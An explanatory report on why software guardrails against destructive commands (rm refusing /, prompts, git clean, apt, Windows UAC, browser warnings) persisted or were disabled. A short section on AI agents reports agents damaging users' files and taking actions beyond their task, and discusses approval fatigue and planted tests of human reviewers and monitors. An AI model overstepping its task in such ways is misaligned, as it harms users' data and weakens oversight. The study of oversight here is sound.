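# Why some software guardrails against catastrophic commands stuck and others were disabled

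## What guardrails against catastrophic commands are, and how to judge them

A software guardrail is a feature meant to prevent a command from causing serious damage. The classic case for having one comes from the command line, where people control a computer by typing instructions. On Linux and similar systems, `rm -rf /tmp/junk` deletes a folder called junk. A stray space after the first slash turns this into `rm -rf / tmp/junk`, which may delete every file on the machine if the user has sufficient privileges. The example comes from the manual of GNU, the free-software project whose version of rm most Linux systems use.

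The shell, the program that reads typed commands, splits the line at its spaces and passes the pieces to rm. Because of the stray space, rm receives two locations instead of one: `/`, the root folder that contains all the others, and `tmp/junk`, which probably does not exist. The letter r makes rm delete folders and everything inside them. The letter f, according to the Linux manual's *rm(1)* page, makes it ignore missing files and never prompt, so rm reports no error for the missing `tmp/junk` and nothing interrupts the deletion of the rest.

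The shell can't undo the command, because it only started rm and kept no copy of the files. For each file, rm asks the operating system to perform an unlink, which deletes a name, according to the Linux manual's *unlink(2)* page. Once a file has no names left and no running program has it open, the system frees its disk space for reuse. An expert with enough time might recover some of the contents, but nobody can count on that. A command is catastrophic if, like this one, it does large damage that nobody can undo with reasonable effort.

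### Four kinds of guardrail

GNU's rm will not delete `/` unless the user adds the option `--no-preserve-root`. This is a refusal, a guardrail that blocks a command unless the user explicitly asks for an override, if one exists. A refusal acts before the command does any harm, and it does not depend on the user's attention, since there is no question to answer wrongly. But a programmer has to foresee the dangerous case, and GNU's rule covers only folders that resolve to `/`. If someone means to delete `/home/ana/old` but types `rm -rf /home/ana/ old`, rm deletes Ana's whole home folder without warning.

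A confirmation prompt also acts before the command takes effect, but it lets the user decide whether to continue. With the option `-I`, for example, rm prompts once before deleting more than three files or a folder with its contents. The user can usually answer with one key or click. A typed confirmation requires the user to enter more, such as the name of the item they are deleting.

Soft delete works after the user gives the command. The program hides the data at once but destroys it only after a set period, and until then the user can restore it. *Are You Sure?*, from Programming in the Twenty-First Century, describes iPhone software that moves a deleted photo to an album called Recently Deleted. To remove the photo for good, the user has to delete it again and confirm.

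A two-person rule requires two people to consent to an action, so that neither can carry it out alone. For example, a company might set up its database so that one engineer's request to delete a table waits until a colleague approves it.

### Slips and mistakes

Which of these guardrails helps depends on what kind of error occurred. In *Errors in Human Performance*, the psychologist Donald Norman (1980) used "mistake" for an error in forming an intention and "slip" for an error in carrying one out. James Reason's chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* makes much the same distinction, defining a slip as a departure from what the person currently intends and a mistake as a departure from a suitable route to the goal.

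The stray space is a slip, because the person wanted to delete junk and hit the space bar by accident. A mistake is an action carried out as intended but based on a false belief. For example, the person might type `rm -rf /tmp/junk` correctly, believing that the folder holds scrap, when a colleague has been keeping the only copy of a customer's records there.

A prompt that repeats the question helps someone who mistyped a command more than someone who meant the command but was mistaken. Norman (1981) argued in *Categorization of Action Slips* that people notice a slip only when some monitoring process compares the intention with the act and finds a gap. A prompt that names its target helps with that comparison. "Delete / and everything in it?" does not fit the wish to delete junk, so a person who reads it will stop. "Delete /tmp/junk and everything in it?" fits the mistaken person's intention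 exactly, so they will answer yes however often the program asks. Norman concluded that this sort of monitoring cannot register an error in the intention itself. A prompt could still catch the occasional mistake by making someone pause or by adding a fact they lacked, such as that a colleague changed the folder two minutes ago, but repeating the question does neither reliably.

Repeating a request does not always expose a slip. In one of Norman's cases, a driver wanted the passenger to adjust the mirror but said "window". The puzzled passenger repeatedly asked what to do, and each time the driver said "window" again. According to Norman, the driver was checking whether the word came out properly, not whether it was the right word. A prompt that asks only "Are you sure?" invites the same kind of check, in which the user confirms having pressed Delete without considering whether that was the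 right command.

Hawaii's false missile alert of January 2018 shows why a confirmation step offers little protection against a mistake. According to UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020), the alert was a mistake rather than a slip from the sender's point of view, because he meant to send it. The US Federal Communications Commission criticised the software's confirmation sequence because it was the same for drills as for real alerts and because it let one employee both issue and confirm an alert. Someone who believes that an alert should go out will also confirm it, so the case for a two-person rule is that a second person might not share the belief.

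Soft delete works for both slips and mistakes, provided somebody notices the error before the recovery period ends. MIT's *Reading 4* (2017), from a course on interface design, also favors undo over confirmation, but for different reasons. Confirmation dialogs slow people down, and frequent ones lose their effect. It says that confirmation may still be justified for operations that are very hard to reverse. It also repeats an unsourced figure of 60% for the share of errors that are slips or memory lapses, and warns that the share varies greatly by context. If the share is anything like that for destructive commands, a guardrail that catches only slips fails to prevent much of the damage.

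### Staying on and stopping damage

People who discuss guardrails often confuse whether a guardrail stays switched on with whether it stops damage. In the opening example, the prompts don't stay on, because whoever types the letter f switches them off.

But a prompt can also stay enabled for years without stopping anything. If a dialog appears every time someone presses Delete, the MIT reading explains, expert users learn to press Delete and then OK as one procedure, without reading the dialog. Habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, contributes to this, and experimenters have measured it with software warnings. At an office copier, users had to type a budget number and then press a key to confirm it. Norman found that one in ten confirmed without checking the number.

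Guardrails on AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by running commands, can fail because they are off or because they are on but useless. Many agents use permission prompts, which ask a person to approve one action, such as running a shell command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent run everything without asking. In 31, the prompts were uninformative because they showed the command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a person who approves `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever the script contains. Counting both groups as "the user approved it" would hide the difference between the two failures. The second can also lead to the first, since the study found that too many uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything.

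### What an approval rate can show

The usual statistic for prompts is the approval rate, the share that people approve. Published approval rates are often very high. People may be approving prompts without reading them, but a high approval rate doesn't prove it. The following example compares four hypothetical reviewers who each see 1,000 prompts, one of which concerns a dangerous command.

| Reviewer | Safe commands approved (of 999) | Dangerous command | Approval rate |
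|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 999 | stopped | 99.9% |
| Approves everything | 999 | approved | 100% |
| Refuses one prompt at random | 998, almost always | approved, almost always | 99.9% |
| Fussy about the wrong things | 979 | approved | 98.0% |

The perfect reviewer and the random one have the same approval rate. The fussy reviewer has the lowest, and so looks the most vigilant, while letting the only dangerous command through. What matters for safety is the catch rate, the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer stops, and the approval rate carries almost no information about it. Let p be the share of prompts that are dangerous, c the catch rate, and f the share of safe commands that the reviewer refuses. Then

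approval rate = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − c).

If one command in 1,000 is dangerous (p = 0.001), catching every dangerous command instead of none lowers the approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points, while refusing 2% of safe commands lowers it by about 2 points. When dangerous commands are rare, the approval rate therefore mostly measures how often people refuse safe ones.

Nobody can infer trust or preference from the number either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, concluded that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving.

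The other 999 prompts in the example are false alarms, meaning prompts raised by safe, intended actions. If the reviewer reads each one carefully for ten seconds, they take about two and three-quarter hours, all to stop one command. A reviewer who answers in one second saves two and a half of those hours and loses nothing on 999 of the 1,000 prompts. Haste is a reasonable response to those odds, but it risks letting the one dangerous command through.

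Routine prompts also weaken the review of dangerous ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, so routine prompts use some of it up before a dangerous one arrives. In its tests, safety was highest when the system referred only some of an agent's actions to the reviewer. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, because users get used to the prompts and start approving without scrutiny.

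Rarity probably makes matters worse. In visual search tasks, such as screening baggage for knives, people miss far more targets when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that miss rates climb from 10% to 30–40% or more, mainly because observers demand stronger evidence before calling something a target. In one simulated baggage task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Reading a command differs from scanning an X-ray, and in some of the search tasks the effect appeared only when observers learned after each trial whether they had been right. Still, 1 in 1,000 is rarer than the target rate in any of the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled.

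Only two kinds of evidence distinguish the perfect reviewer from the one who approves everything. The first is whether damage occurred. This evidence accumulates slowly, because if 1 in 1,000 prompts is for a dangerous command, a reviewer needs about 30,000 prompts to see thirty of them, and somebody loses real data with every miss. The second is how the reviewer responds to dangerous commands planted by a tester. Airports test screeners this way by projecting fictitious guns and explosives into X-ray images of real luggage, and screeners whose monthly score falls too low go back for training.

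Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, applied the method to permission prompts. In one arm of the experiment, 34 people without software backgrounds approved or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Their task required 11 of the actions, and Yan had planted the other 7, which went beyond it. Participants approved 94% of the required actions and 40% of the planted ones. Twelve of the 34 approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet that the task gave no reason to delete. The overall approval rate was about 73%, whereas a perfect reviewer would have approved 61%, and that target would change with the proportion of actions that overreached. Most of the planted actions were minor, and they made up more than a third of the total, so the 60% catch rate may well be higher than people would achieve in ordinary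 use.

Planted tests also have weaknesses. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that planting known targets in a search task helps people detect the rare real ones, but only those that resemble the planted targets. The test therefore changes how well reviewers perform, and it covers only dangers that the tester thought of. People also behave differently when they suspect a test, which is why Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, expect such tests to overstate real detection. They still propose planted flaws as the measure of human review inside AI companies. Outside testers have tried the method on the companies' automated monitors, but as of November 2026 nobody had published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors.

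There are seven kinds of evidence on guardrails, each with a gap. Design records give developers' reasons for a default but seldom count the accidents it prevented. Usage data count approvals but don't show which were dangerous. Laboratory experiments can introduce a known danger, but their participants have little to lose. Hospital trials observe real work, but they study medical orders rather than deletions. Incident reports leave out the accidents that guardrails prevented. Records of two-person rules describe the rule more often than its results, and tests of approval gates for AI agents tend to present dangers far more often than they occur in real use.

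## The written record of command-line defaults

The developers of rm argued on public mailing lists about its refusal to delete `/`, and they published every change to the code. Few guardrails have such a full record of why someone added them and who objected.

### How rm came to refuse `/`

The refusal began at Sun Microsystems, which made Solaris, a version of Unix (the older family of operating systems on which Linux is modelled). *Slash is Safe* (Beck, 2004) recounts how some Sun engineers were swapping stories about `rm -rf /` one Friday afternoon when one asked why they didn't fix rm. John Beck did, and the code was trivial. But a reviewer wanted him to also change the copy of rm that Solaris kept for strict conformance with POSIX, the standard for how Unix-like systems behave, and Sun's standards expert warned that this might violate it. POSIX allowed rm to refuse only two targets,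 `.` and `..`, the names every folder contains for itself and the folder above it.

In March 2003, Beck asked the standards committee for a change. His request, reproduced in the Unix Stack Exchange answer in *since when do the posix and gnu rm not delete*, was mainly about scripts, which are files of commands that run without anyone typing them. A script might contain `rm -rf $VARIABLE1/$VARIABLE2`, where the shell replaces each variable with its value. If neither variable is set, the shell replaces both with nothing, and rm receives `/`. Beck wrote that there was "no plausible circumstance" in which anyone would want that result. According to the same answer, some of Sun's customers had this kind of accident when they misapplied a Solaris patch.

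Several committee members replied that the standard was fine and that `/` deserved no special treatment. They were persuaded by a technicality rather than common sense. Deleting `/` and everything in it would eventually mean deleting `.` and `..`, which rm could already refuse to do, so refusing at the start only anticipated a later refusal. Beck was amazed that this worked. The argument is weak because, in the current standard (The Open Group, 2024), rm skips `.` and `..` as it goes through a folder's contents, so it would never reach the forbidden step. Still, the argument let the committee treat the change as an application of an old rule. The committee accepted the request in May 2003, and the refusal became part of POSIX in the 2008 edition.

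GNU added the option `--preserve-root` in November 2003 but left it off by default. An optional guardrail does little against slips, because people who type a space by accident have no reason to turn on protection beforehand. The manual at the time described `rm -rf /` as having few legitimate uses, and in a footnote the developers asked any reader who knew of one to write to them.

On 31 August 2006, Paul Eggert, a GNU developer, pointed out that the draft standard now required the refusal and that Solaris 10 already had it (Eggert 2006, *coreutils 'rm /' incompatibility with 2006-06-30 draft POSIX*). He called the Solaris behaviour "traditional", although it was only a few years old. Jim Meyering, who maintained the package, agreed the next day and added that the timing suited the release schedule (Meyering 2006). Eggert installed the new default on 2 September, almost three years after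 the option was added, and the release of 18 September included it, according to the Coreutils change log.

When rm refuses to delete the root directory, it also prints the option that overrides the refusal. Labushev (2014), in *recent updates*, posted the message, which ends "use --no-preserve-root to override this failsafe". Anyone who sees the message therefore learns the option, but its length makes it hard to type by accident.

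Until 2016, users could shorten the override `--no-preserve-root` to `--n`, because GNU programs accept any shortened form of a long option that fits only one option. A user's report, GNU's *Add '--no-preserve-roots' flag to 'rm' for better safety* (2016), warned that someone could trick a user into typing `--n`, and that a file with that name could have the same effect. If someone typed `rm -rf / *` in a folder containing such a file, the shell would replace `*` with the names of the files there, and rm would read `--n` as an option. The same day, the patch in Brady (2016), in *rm*, added a dummy option, `--no-preserve-root-`, with a hyphen at the end. Every shortened form now fits two options, so rm rejects it as ambiguous and accepts only the full 18 characters.

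This history suggests that a refusal lasts because almost nobody legitimately needs the command it blocks and because the override is long and specific. Other command-line defaults, including some of rm's own, fit this explanation less well.

### What the check compares

The check works however the user writes the path. Each file system, meaning a disk or part of a disk with its own index of files, has a device number, and each file or folder on it has an inode number. Together the two numbers identify a folder. Before deleting a folder, rm compares both numbers with those of `/` and refuses if they match.

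A guardrail can keep its name and default setting through a rewrite and still lose part of its protection. Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, has been replacing GNU's basic commands with versions written in the programming language Rust. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35349* (2026), the Rust rm compared the text of the path instead of the numbers, so a link from `/tmp/rootlink` to `/` got past the check. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35338* (2026) describes a similar flaw in the Rust version of chmod, a command that changes file permissions. With its protection switched on, it blocked `/` but allowed `/../`, which is the same folder. An outside audit found 113 issues of varying severity across the Rust commands, and according to the discussion under Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils*, Ubuntu 26.04 still uses GNU's rm.

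GNU's rm repeats the comparison for every folder it enters. Eggert doubted this was necessary, since he couldn't see how a deletion that started below `/` could reach it. Meyering answered that a bind mount, which makes a folder appear at a second place in the tree, can put `/` inside the folder that someone is deleting. rm would eventually detect the loop, but probably "far too late to do any good".

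The check protects only `/` itself, so it misses Ana's home folder in the earlier example. It also misses `rm -rf /*`, because the shell replaces `/*` with `/bin`, `/etc`, `/home` and the rest before rm starts. None of these is `/`, so rm deletes them one after another, with nearly the same result as deleting `/`. If the variable `dir` is empty, `rm -rf "$dir"/` becomes `rm -rf /`, which rm refuses, but `rm -rf "$dir"/*` becomes `rm -rf /*`, which it carries out. The Stack Exchange answer lists other causes of the same accident, including a misspelled variable name and automatic completion that inserts a space before `/*`.

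A rule in rm doesn't apply to other programs that delete files. Josh Good told a Unix history mailing list that systemd, which manages background services on most Linux systems, had its own deletion code and didn't follow rm's rule about `.` and `..`.

GNU later added a wider check, `--preserve-root=all`. Meyering (2018), in *[PATCH] rm*, had to read the code to find out how it worked. With this option, rm compares the device number of each folder the user names with that of its parent folder. If they differ, the folder is probably the top of a separate disk, such as a backup drive, and rm skips it. Users have to turn this check on, which was also the weakness of the original option in 2003.

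Ubuntu users argued over whether so narrow a check was worth having. In the bug report *rm does not preserve root by default*, which concerned the versions of Ubuntu from 2007, Luciano Montanaro objected that there are endless ways to wipe a system and that a slight variation would do the same damage. A user called Mark, with more than ten years of Linux behind him, replied with an accident of his own. He had meant to set a variable and then delete the folder it named, but he left out the semicolon between the two commands:

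`f=/path/to/somedir rm -rf $f/`

The shell fills in `$f` before it gives the variable its new value, so rm received `/`. Montanaro was right about the number of other routes, but empty variables, stray spaces and missing semicolons all tend to produce exactly `/`, which makes it a good target for a narrow check.

In the same thread, Andrew Hohenstein compared the refusal to Windows warning boxes, which people dismiss without reading. The comparison doesn't hold for a command entered by mistake, because the refusal comes with no prompt to dismiss. It holds better for people who paste commands from a forum, since, as he noted, they will paste `--no-preserve-root` too.

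Hohenstein also wrote that he had never run the command by accident and knew nobody who had. The available evidence consists of personal accounts like his and Mark's, because rm prints its refusal on the screen and nobody collects the messages. Nobody knows how many systems the default has saved since 2006. Its survival is only weak evidence that it saved many, because a refusal that rarely appears annoys few people, so few have a reason to remove it.

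### Standards and old scripts

Unlike rm, chmod and chown will act recursively on `/` by default, despite the danger. The chmod command changes who may read, write or run a file, and chown changes who owns it. Applied to everything under `/`, either can leave a system unusable. GNU's manual calls them arguably more dangerous than rm in this use, because they work much faster and so damage more files before an alert user can interrupt them. The comparison is arguable partly because the contents of the files survive. Both commands have a `--preserve-root` option, but it is off by default because, according to the manual, tradition and POSIX require them to work on `/`. The manual suggests that users who want the protection set it up themselves.

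Nobody in the 2006 exchange named a legitimate use for `chmod -R` on `/`. Eggert proposed the new default for `rm` and noted that it was not the default for the other commands. All of them had the same option and the same long override, but the option became the default only where the standard required the command to refuse, and not where the standard required it to carry out the request.

The developers of FreeBSD, another Unix-like system, made its rm refuse `/` in October 2004, with the log message "Find out how flame-proof my underwear really is". At first the refusal didn't apply when a user had asked for strict POSIX behaviour. bapt (2015), in *protecting against rm -rf / is now POSIXLY_CORRECT*, removed this exception because by then POSIX required rm to refuse.

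Age helps a refusal survive objections, even from someone with a reasonable use for the blocked command. In *rm*, Walsh (2017) complained that `rm -rf .` no longer worked. Walsh wanted to delete the contents of the current folder but keep two other folders that a bind mount had made appear inside it. The command was refused because its target was `.`. Walsh argued that GNU policy forbade dropping a feature merely because POSIX had changed, and asked for the old behaviour to be restored as the default.

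The record contradicted the complaint about dates. Blake (2017), in *Why were Gnu coding standards violated in favor of posix*, found the same refusal in the 1997 and 2001 standards, and elsewhere in the thread he traced it to 1998 in GNU's code. Eggert found it in the first POSIX standard for rm, from 1992. In an earlier round of the dispute, which GNU (2012) logged, another developer had tried a commercial Unix from 2000, and it refused too. The 7th Edition of Unix did something like what Walsh wanted, since `rm -r .` emptied the folder and reported success without removing the folder itself.

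Blake was willing to accept a new option but not a new default, because changing the default would break behavior that script writers had relied on for 20 years. Eggert agreed, citing the "dead weight of history". The rule was originally meant to prevent an accident. In some shells, the pattern in `rm -r .*`, which people type to delete hidden files, also matches `..`, so the command reaches the folder above. By 2017, however, the developers were defending the rule on the grounds that it was old. It probably helped that the refusal causes little inconvenience, since anyone it blocks can usually give the folder's full path instead.

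Old scripts can also keep a guardrail from becoming the default. With `--one-file-system`, rm skips any folder that is on a different disk from the one the user named, which would save a backup drive attached inside that folder. In *Bricking systems using rm*, a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, josh (2016) thought that the option probably should be the default but that, unlike `--preserve-root`, it "might actually break real scripts in the wild". This is one reader's judgement, not a decision by the developers, but it fits the first half of the explanation, since scripts hardly ever need to delete `/`, while some may well need to delete a folder that spans two disks. Another reader suggested giving the option a single letter so that people would get used to typing `rm -rfo`.

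### A question for every file

The older protection for rm is a prompt. Many people and some systems define an alias that makes the shell replace `rm` with `rm -i`, which asks about every file. In the Ubuntu thread, Adam Porter wanted this for everyone. Under the POSIX rules, `rm -i` asks once before entering a folder, once for each file and once more before removing the folder, so deleting a folder of 1,000 files takes 1,002 answers. For this reason, rm also has the option `-I`, which asks once. The Linux manual describes it as less intrusive than `-i` while still protecting against most mistakes.

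The `rm -i` alias fails when it is most needed. It turns `rm -rf / tmp/junk` into `rm -i -rf / tmp/junk`, and POSIX requires rm to ignore any `-i` that comes before an `-f`. People with the most files to delete have the strongest reason to add `-f`, since it saves them from confirming each deletion. However, `-f` doesn't affect rm's refusal to delete `/`.

An alias is also easy to bypass. In *rm misbehavior*, an exchange on an Ubuntu mailing list, an adviser put a backslash in front of a command to make sure no alias was used. He then sketched a replacement for rm that asks "Are you SURE???" whenever someone uses the force option and requires the answer "yes". His version asks for confirmation in the case where the alias doesn't, though people who use that option every day will see the question just as often.

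A user named shimei (2009, in *Wheeler*) guarded against accidental deletion by keeping a file called `-i` in the root folder. If he ran `rm -rf *` there by mistake, the shell would include `-i` in the list of names, and rm would read it as an option and ask before deleting. The guard relies on the same confusion between names and options that made a file called `--n` dangerous. It doesn't work against `rm -rf /*`, because the shell then produces the name `/-i`, which rm treats as an ordinary file.

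### Git, MySQL, Elasticsearch and apt

Git, the program that most programmers use to record the history of their code, has a command called `git clean` that deletes files Git isn't tracking. Git has no copy of these files, so it can't restore them. The command's name resembles `make clean`, a common command for deleting files that the next build will recreate. In 2007, Git's maintainer, Junio Hamano, made `git clean` require `-f` before deleting anything, because too many people were typing it when they meant `make clean` (Hamano 2007, *clean*). The requirement had previously been an optional setting. Turning it on by default broke some of Git's own tests, so Hamano added `-f` in six places in one test file and turned the requirement off at the top of another.

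This refusal has been the default since 2007, although the explanation predicts that it would not last. Everyone who uses `git clean` for its purpose needs the blocked command, and the override is two characters. Some users did switch the refusal off, including the Git developer Jeff King. In January 2024 a contributor, Sergey Organov, suggested removing the setting that disables it, since he couldn't see why anyone would want that setting. King (2024), in *what should "git clean -n -f [-d] [-x] &lt;pattern&gt;" do?*, asked him to keep the setting, calling the default "a pointless roadblock" for people who know that the command is destructive. King said he had disabled the refusal in 2007, after two years of typing plain `git clean`.

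Hamano himself sometimes found the refusal irritating. He would have preferred plain `git clean` to list what it would delete, as `git clean -n` does. But Hamano (2024) said that many changes he wants to make to Git remain a fantasy, because he has to protect the existing users, a "silent majority" who don't write to the list. Their silence also limits the evidence. The mailing list preserves King's reasons for switching the rule off, but someone who typed `git clean` by mistake, saw the refusal and moved on had nothing to report.

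In MySQL, a widely used database program, a command to delete or change rows applies to the whole table if the user leaves out the condition that says which rows. With the option `--safe-updates`, which has the alias `--i-am-a-dummy`, MySQL's command-line client rejects commands to delete or change rows unless they include a condition on an indexed column or a limit on the number of rows. The option is off by default in that client and on by default in the graphical tool, MySQL Workbench. Users and scripts often change every row of a table on purpose, so a universal refusal would block a lot of legitimate work. Workbench users can turn the rule off for the rest of the session with `SET SQL_SAFE_UPDATES = 0`.

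Elasticsearch, a search engine that stores data in collections called indices, used to let users delete every index with one wildcard, much like `rm -rf /*`, unless an administrator changed a setting to forbid it. Version 8.0, released in 2022, forbids this by default, so users now have to name each index. Wildcards have legitimate uses, such as deleting a month of old logs, but a script can look up the names and then delete the indices one by one. The change also came in a major version, when users expect to repair some of their scripts.

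apt, which installs and removes programs on Ubuntu and related systems, used a typed confirmation for its worst case. Before removing packages that the system needs in order to work, it asked the user to type "Yes, do as I say!" In November 2021 Linus Sebastian, who runs the YouTube channel Linus Tech Tips, was trying to install the games program Steam on Pop!_OS, a version of Linux based on Ubuntu. A packaging fault meant that apt could install Steam only by removing the desktop. The graphical installer failed, so he turned to the command line, where apt listed the packages it would remove and warned him that the step was potentially harmful. He typed the phrase and lost his desktop.

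The phrase was long, but it was the same for every dangerous removal, and apt printed it for the user to copy. Sebastian also wasn't trying to remove a desktop; he wanted to play a game and had to get past the prompt to do it. Soon afterwards, apt's developers stopped the program from proposing to remove essential packages to resolve such conflicts. The `apt` command now refuses to remove them unless the user adds `--allow-remove-essential`, an override whose name describes the danger.

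| Default | Legitimate need for the blocked command | Override | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| rm refuses `/` | almost none | `--no-preserve-root`, in full | on since 2006 |
| rm refuses `.` | some | none, but the full path works | on since at least 1998 |
| chmod and chown refuse `/` | little | `--no-preserve-root` | never the default |
| rm stays on one disk | some scripts | omit the option | never the default |
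| `git clean` needs `-f` | everyone who uses it | `-f`, or a setting | on since 2007; some users disable it |
| MySQL rejects unrestricted changes | common | a setting | on only in Workbench |
| Elasticsearch rejects wildcards | some | a setting | on since 2022 |
| apt guards essential packages | rare | a typed phrase, later an option | prompt failed in 2021; now a refusal |

The proposed explanation fits rm's refusal of `/` and the change to apt. It doesn't fit chmod, which meets both conditions but never got a refusal by default, or `git clean`, which meets neither but has kept one. This is partly because developers and users make separate decisions. Developers decide whether to turn a refusal on and keep it based heavily on standards and on the scripts that a change would break. Users turn a refusal off or override it when it blocks something they legitimately want to do, as King and Sebastian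 did.

Whether the mistaken command already contains the override seems to matter more than the override's length. Someone who types `git clean` instead of `make clean` won't add `-f`, because `make clean` doesn't need it, so requiring those two characters is enough to stop that slip. The same flag wouldn't protect `/`, because someone who types `rm -rf / tmp/junk` by mistake has already included it. Since 2009 Git has required a second `-f` before `git clean` deletes another Git project inside the folder, but people who type the first by habit can easily add another. Hamano called this a "misfeature" and suggested replacing it with `--nested-repo-too`, an option that names what the user would lose.

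## Usage data and interviews: how often people approve, ignore or switch off prompts

Many programs report how users answer their prompts, so software companies can count the decisions of people who never write to a mailing list. Microsoft published such counts for Windows, researchers working with Google and Mozilla published them for web browsers, and Anthropic published them for its coding agent. The counts cover millions of real decisions but seldom record which actions were dangerous.

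### User Account Control in Windows Vista

Before Windows Vista, which came out in late 2006, most home users ran Windows as administrators, so every program they started could change any part of the system. Windows XP had made this the default because many older programs failed without full rights. According to Microsoft's *Evolving the Windows 11 User Model*, software makers then had no incentive to write programs that needed fewer rights.

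User Account Control (UAC), which Microsoft introduced in Vista, gives an administrator two security tokens at sign-in. These are records of rights, one with ordinary rights and one with full rights. Windows attaches a token to each program and checks it whenever the program tries to open a file or change a setting. Programs normally get the ordinary token. When a program needs full rights, for example to install software or turn off the firewall, Windows switches to a protected screen that other programs can't imitate and asks the user to approve. An administrator only has to click, while anyone else has to enter an administrator's password. UAC protects the system rather than the user's own documents, which a program with ordinary rights can delete without a prompt.

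Vista users at first saw at least one prompt in half of their sessions, according to *User Account Control*, a post by Fathi, then the Microsoft vice president responsible for the core of Windows. After Vista's first big update, the share was 33%. A session lasted from signing in to signing out, up to 24 hours. Fathi also reported that the number of different programs and tasks causing prompts fell 78% by August 2008, from 775,312 to 168,149.

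Some of this decline would have happened anyway. People install most of their software while a computer is new, so prompts become rarer as it ages, as Fathi acknowledged. But many software makers also rewrote their programs to work with ordinary rights, because customers were annoyed by programs that raised a prompt every time they started. Microsoft's later history of UAC calls it extremely successful at bringing about this change. The change protects the system even when users approve every prompt without reading it, because a bug in a program that runs with ordinary rights can't wreck the system.

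Microsoft was slower than other companies to fix its own software. Windows caused about 40% of all prompts, and its components accounted for 17 of the 50 most frequent prompts in the original Vista and 29 after the update. Fathi attributed the rise to other companies cutting their prompts faster. Someone who downloaded a program with Microsoft's browser often had to answer two prompts in a row, one from the browser and one from UAC.

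Home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% after the update. Fathi worried that they were answering out of habit. If fatigue were the main cause, approval should have fallen as prompts became rarer, but it rose slightly. Perhaps the remaining prompts were more often for changes people wanted, or the habit had already formed. It's impossible to tell from these figures, because nobody knows what the other tenth of the prompts were about or whether people were right to refuse them.

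In one of Microsoft's laboratory studies, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they had seen a UAC prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one. With new designs that named the program's origin and highlighted verified publishers, 83% could explain it. Fathi didn't report how many people took part in either test. The tests measured whether people understood the prompt, not whether they would have refused a harmful program.

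Microsoft's *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008) reported that UAC was on in 88% of consumer sessions, up from 84%. The data came from 9 million sessions between October and December 2007 and excluded Microsoft's own computers. Many people believed instead that most users switched UAC off. In March 2008 the editor of the magazine *Maximum PC* wrote that they did so "after mere moments".

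So the magazine was wrong about most users, but the 88% figure is not evidence that they valued the prompt. One customer complained of being asked "if I want to do what I just told the computer to do". Fathi admitted that the setting for turning UAC off was hard to find, and people tend to leave defaults alone. The data also came from customers who had volunteered to share it, and who may differ from other customers.

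### What Windows 7 changed, and the prompt in 2026

Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* describes how Windows 7 began letting users choose among four levels, from a prompt for every system change, as in Vista, to no prompts. At the new default level, Windows still prompted users when a program tried to change the system, but no longer when they changed Windows settings themselves.

To achieve this, Microsoft let certain trusted programs take full rights without asking. Attackers then found ways to exploit those programs. *Evolving the Windows User Model* (spoofy, 2025), a post by a member of a Microsoft security team, gives the example of Event Viewer, which displays system logs. Event Viewer looked up the location of a helper program in two places in the Windows settings database. The first was normally empty, but any program with ordinary rights could write to it. Malicious software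 could therefore enter the location of the attacker's program there and start Event Viewer, which would launch that program with full rights and no prompt. According to Microsoft's history, a public collection lists 79 ways around UAC, and more than 40 kinds of malicious software have used such methods.

Prompts become rarer when programs stop needing full rights or when they get those rights without asking. Users welcome both changes equally, and a count of prompts can't distinguish them, but granting full rights without a prompt gave attackers a way to obtain those rights.

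Microsoft has since built a successor called Administrator protection, which removes nearly all silent approvals. It keeps full rights in a separate, hidden account. By default, users confirm their identity, such as with a fingerprint or PIN, each time a program needs those rights. spoofy expected Administrator protection to produce more prompts than current versions of Windows but far fewer than Vista, and wrote that it would eventually become the default.

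As of autumn 2026, almost 20 years after Vista, Windows still uses the older UAC prompt unless somebody turns on Administrator protection. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* records that the company listed the feature in an October 2025 update and then withdrew it. *August 27, 2026—KB5120998* (2026) describes the update that resumed the rollout, but *What's new in Windows 11, version 26H2 for IT pros* (2026) still lists the feature as off by default.

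Existing software is probably part of the reason, as it was for the stricter options of rm. Microsoft advises against Administrator protection on computers that need Hyper-V or the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which run other operating systems inside Windows. Under the feature, programs that run with full rights also lose access to the settings and network logins of the user's normal account. Microsoft has also become more cautious about the feature's strength. Its documentation calls the separation of accounts a new security boundary, meaning a barrier whose flaws Microsoft commits to fixing, but the August notes say that the feature "is not classified as a formal security boundary".

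### Browser warnings that people heeded and ignored

A browser shows a full-page warning when a site is on a list of known sources of malware (malicious software) or phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords). It shows a different warning when it can't verify a site's certificate, the digital document that proves the site's identity. This may mean that someone is intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has just set up the certificate wrongly or let it expire.

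Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, counted 25.4 million of these warnings in Firefox and Chrome, mostly in May and June 2013, among users whose browsers shared usage data. Users clicked through the following shares to reach the site:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

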